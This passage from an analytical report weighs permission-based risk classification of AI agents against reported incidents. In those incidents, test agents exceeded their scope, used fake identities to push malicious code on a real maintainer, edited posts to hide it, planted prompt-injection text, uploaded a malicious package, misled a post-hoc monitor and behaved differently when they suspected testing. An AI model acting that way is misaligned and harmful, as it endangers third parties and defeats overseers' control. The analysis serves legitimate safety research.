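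If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the 14 attacks that ZTAC held for a person to review, about 12 would go through, raising the number of successful attacks from 2 to 14. ZTAC's reviewers might do better, because they see the real file instead of a misleading name, but Commey didn't test this. Most commercial agents show reviewers much less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical request is a raw command on a single line.

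ZTAC prompted for approval eight times in 46 operations. At that rate, a developer would see 50 prompts after about 290 operations, which a long coding session could easily exceed. Narrower permissions would probably trigger prompts more often.

Writing rules in advance doesn't reliably prevent agents from overreaching. In an experiment in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies they wrote blocked less overreach than having a person or a model review each action. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

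Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. In a separate test, after Anthropic had improved it, it missed 7% of attacks built by Apollo Research. It may do worse when an agent goes too far without an attacker's influence. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

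With an automatic reviewer, what a coding agent can do depends partly on another model's judgment, so two agents with identical permissions can have different effective authority if their reviewers differ. A sandbox avoids this problem, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new ability.

Another option is to ask for approval less often. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an approval system on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and needed only 0.75 requests per task, with simulated users answering them. But the system never asked about actions its policy already allowed, so when the policy had no limit on total spending, splitting a large payment into small ones avoided approval every time. Whoever writes the policy has to anticipate such cases, which for a coding agent means anticipating what a command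 might do in a project that doesn't exist yet.

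## Seven models tested with the same internet access

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents built on seven models the same kind of task and the same internet access. A minority of the agents targeted real people. The incident is a rare record of what different models did with the same authority on the real internet. However, AISI hadn't set out to learn whether permissions or models matter more, and its tests had flaws that a planned experiment would avoid.

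The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent breaks into a practice network and retrieves a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran 122 tests to compare an existing practice network with a new one. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents ran in sandboxes that separated them from AISI's other systems.

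AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests, to measure the most that the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. On 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

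### Ten runs out of 122

AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine runs therefore used Mythos 5, which matches the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and the other five models in the remaining 44. AISI didn't name those five, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

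| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with any | Share of runs | Expected runs if the model made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3.6 |

Classifying these agents by internet access alone would give all 122 runs the same rating. The last column shows how many runs in each group would involve misbehavior at the overall rate of 8.2%. Mythos 5 misbehaved in more than twice that many runs, and at about seven times the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two models about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

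In the worst run, an agent using Mythos 5 wrongly treated an unrelated public open-source project as part of its task and tried to insert malicious code into it. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

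GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It used accounts with outside services and put attack code on a server reachable from the public internet. OpenAI reports that the setup didn't work and there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted the server. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

### Why these rates are weak evidence

The runs weren't independent, although the 2% figure assumes they were. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's only bad run was affected. According to OpenAI, the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Without that token, GPT-5.6 Sol might have had no bad runs, or it might have found another route.

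The leftover accounts also made the agents' authority slightly unequal. All of them had the same internet connection, but an agent that started on 27 July could use an account that didn't exist on 25 July, even though AISI's configuration would have looked the same on both days.

Some of the task instructions were faulty too. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the error marked the intended entry point as off limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions. If Mythos 5 received more than its share of faulty prompts, its rate would be too high. But the faults can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions.

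AISI also attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the count of 17 against 2 exaggerates the difference between the models. Counting runs is a better measure. Even so, finding no such actions by the other five models is weak evidence about any one of them. If the five shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without incident about 12% of the time.

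### The same test in 100 simulated scenarios

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, made a larger and better-controlled comparison. It tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios resembling the incident. Each agent received a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model made up the results of the agent's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran each scenario two to five times per model and recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

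| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
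| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 attempted a delivery about nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the ratio of seven in the real incident. The agents didn't share accounts this time, and each model faced the same scenarios, so leftovers from other agents' runs and an uneven share of bad prompts can't explain the gap. This is much stronger evidence than the original 122 runs that models with the same permissions behave differently. Earlier experiments on payments and stored approvals found similar differences, but in those an attacker had planted the harmful instruction, whereas here nobody had asked for the harmful action.

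The reasons for stopping, in the last column, matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it ran into obstacles, and Opus 5.5 mostly because it judged the attack to be out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5's rate could rise in an environment with fewer obstacles, so a low rate under one set of permissions doesn't guarantee a low rate under a broader set.

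Classifying the models by ability wouldn't have predicted the results in this table either. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater ability may partly explain the rise from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attempted a delivery in only one of 300 runs. Restraint seems to vary separately from ability, and a training-compute threshold measures neither directly.

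The low rates for the newest models may be misleading, because those models often suspected that they were being tested on whether they respect the limits they've been given. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer Anthropic models behave better or just recognize the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs and might have gone further with more. The scenarios also copy an incident that Mythos 5 caused, which may give that model a larger lead than other hacking challenges would.

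Anthropic tested some of the same models on a different task, which had no solution within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was again the worst, so the order of the models may carry over from one test to another. The rates clearly don't, since a rate of 1% or less in AISI's scenarios became roughly 30% in Anthropic's. An insurer who multiplied a model's published rate by the worst loss its permissions allow could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

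### Access that AISI had already judged acceptable

AISI had also given earlier models open internet access. It writes that the risk "was judged to be acceptable" for them and that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models advanced. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

This is a problem for a classification based only on permissions. AISI replaced the models but kept the permissions the same, so a review triggered only by a new permission would never have started. AISI now plans to require staff to justify internet access each time, which would at least make them look at the model they are about to test.

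A defender of classification by authority could reply that the classification was right, and that AISI was wrong to discount it because the models seemed well behaved. Open internet access always allowed an agent to deceive strangers, so a careful assessor would have rated it as dangerous years ago. This is a fair description of AISI's error. Under the ARC framework, for example, all 122 runs would probably have been in the top tier, since an agent with no real-time oversight scores a 3. But AISI had a reason to discount the rating, because its job was to measure what models could do with realistic access, and a rating that is the same for every model doesn't help anyone decide when that access has become too dangerous.

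It is still unclear whether the earlier judgment was sound. According to iTnews, AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by August for similar behavior it might have missed. If many older models did the same thing unnoticed, the permissions would have been the better guide to risk. Finding no such cases would suggest that the models made the difference.

### Persuading someone who has the right

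The agent in the worst run had no permission to change the open-source project, but it tried to get the maintainer, who had that permission, to change it. A list of the agent's permissions would have included only two relevant entries, opening accounts and sending messages, which an honest programmer also uses to report a bug.

The take-grant model allows for something similar, since one program can acquire a right with another's help. A maintainer could be a node in such a diagram. Let P be the agent's own rights, h₁, h₂ and so on the people it can contact, and R(h) the rights that person h holds. Then the agent's effective authority is at most

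P ∪ R(h₁) ∪ R(h₂) ∪ …

This limit is useful for a refund assistant that can write only to one accountant, because the shop can list the accountant's rights and decide whether to accept them all. An agent on the open internet can write to almost anyone with a public address, so its limit covers nearly everything anyone can do. The limit would be the same for every agent with a similar connection.

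The limit also leaves out how likely a person is to agree. In the take-grant model, a program either has a right to pass on or doesn't, whereas a maintainer reads the message, looks at the code and decides. The decision depends partly on how convincingly the model writes and partly on how careful the maintainer is, which the agent's deployer may know nothing about.

A deployer could make contact with outsiders a separate permission and put agents that have it in a higher risk class. That would have flagged AISI's agents. But it wouldn't distinguish one customer service agent from another, because they all need to talk to people, and a list of permissions can't show what an agent might persuade those people to do.

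The agent also planted text for other people's AI coding tools to read, making it the attacker in a prompt injection rather than the target it was in earlier sections. The damage this text could do depended on those tools' permissions, which AISI had no way to list.

People stopped the attack. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". That vigilance may not be typical, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents let most of the dangerous commands through. The two situations aren't directly comparable, though, because a maintainer who receives unexpected code from a stranger has more reason to be suspicious than a tester who has already reviewed dozens of routine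 requests.

### What AISI meant to allow

Whether the agents exceeded their authority depends on whether AISI's intent, the instructions or the network connection set the limits. According to OpenAI, AISI meant to authorize attacks only on the practice networks. The instructions named those networks but didn't specify what internet use was allowed. The network connection let the agents contact anyone.

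After reading the published prompt, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models broke no rules but "found loopholes in the rules". He compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. On this reading, the fault lies in how AISI worded the models' permissions.

Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the worst run, just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With all 16 included, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

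So a clear prohibition would probably have prevented most of the attacks, which supports Schneier. But three in 25 is 12%, far too high a rate to treat the prohibition as a limit on authority. Models might follow instructions more reliably in the prompt, where they normally appear, than in a summary.

Asking the model in advance wouldn't have shown whether it would attack either. When the summary contained enough clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when the researchers let it resume the task. Five other models showed a similar mismatch between their answers and their actions, although for three of them it mostly disappeared when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real.

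AISI never deliberately allowed the agents to deceive strangers, so deception was not part of their granted authority. It was part of their effective authority from the start, because only the wording of the prompt restricted it. Anthropic describes an even wider gap between granted and effective authority in four incidents of its own. According to their instructions, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration mistake by the people who built the environment gave them full access. A gap can also open without any mistake in the grant. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left a controlled environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported.

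An assessor could have found the gap beforehand for AISI's and Anthropic's agents by testing what the network allowed instead of reading the instructions. In OpenAI's case, the assessor would have had to find the flaw in the enclosure before the model did.

### Was "internet access" too broad a grant?

An obvious objection is that AISI never applied least authority. Its agents needed to download tools, and it gave them unrestricted internet access. In his post *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions. Given that the filters were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also places the responsibility on AISI: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

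The reply is right about how to prevent the incident. AISI could have divided internet access into four rights: downloading from approved addresses, reading the rest of the web, creating accounts and publishing, and contacting people. The agents needed only the first, and perhaps the second. The actions that AISI describes as most serious all required the right to create accounts and publish or the right to contact people. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its practice networks. In its October summary, AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. Anthropic believes that its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

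The finer list would also improve the classification. "Internet access" puts an agent that looks up documentation in the same class as one that can open accounts and write to strangers, whereas the four rights would put them in different classes. Some of the apparent weakness of classifying agents by authority therefore comes from a badly drawn list.

But the reply doesn't explain why the models behaved differently, since all seven had the same broad grant. Five of them did nothing out of scope in 44 runs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the incident as evidence about the models. He told Scientific American that developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this kind of behavior and still can't. He and Mitchell don't really contradict each other, since the model was likely to attack once the broad grant made that possible.

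Narrow rights can also be hard to define. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent using Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 real systems installed it. A rule about addresses would have allowed this, because an agent asked to download Python tools needs to reach PyPI, and almost any approved list would include it. The rule has to separate downloading from uploading, and someone has to make that distinction for each service an agent may use.

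Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure in the incidents was a lack of monitoring. In Anthropic's tests, live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behavior. But a separate monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. An agent can apparently mislead an automated reviewer without trying to, so a deployer who relies on review to lower an agent's risk class should find out what the reviewer looks at.

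Least authority also helps less when an agent's job requires contact with people. AISI could take away its agents' ability to write to strangers because the exercise never required it, but the refund assistant has to write to customers. If the shop follows the usual advice and requires approval for refunds above 200 euros, the assistant also has to write to the manager who approves them, who may be able to approve 20,000 euros. The shop can limit whom the assistant contacts, show the manager the order record next to the assistant's summary, and cap what any one manager can approve in a day. But how often the manager approves refunds the shop doesn't owe will still depend on what the assistant writes.
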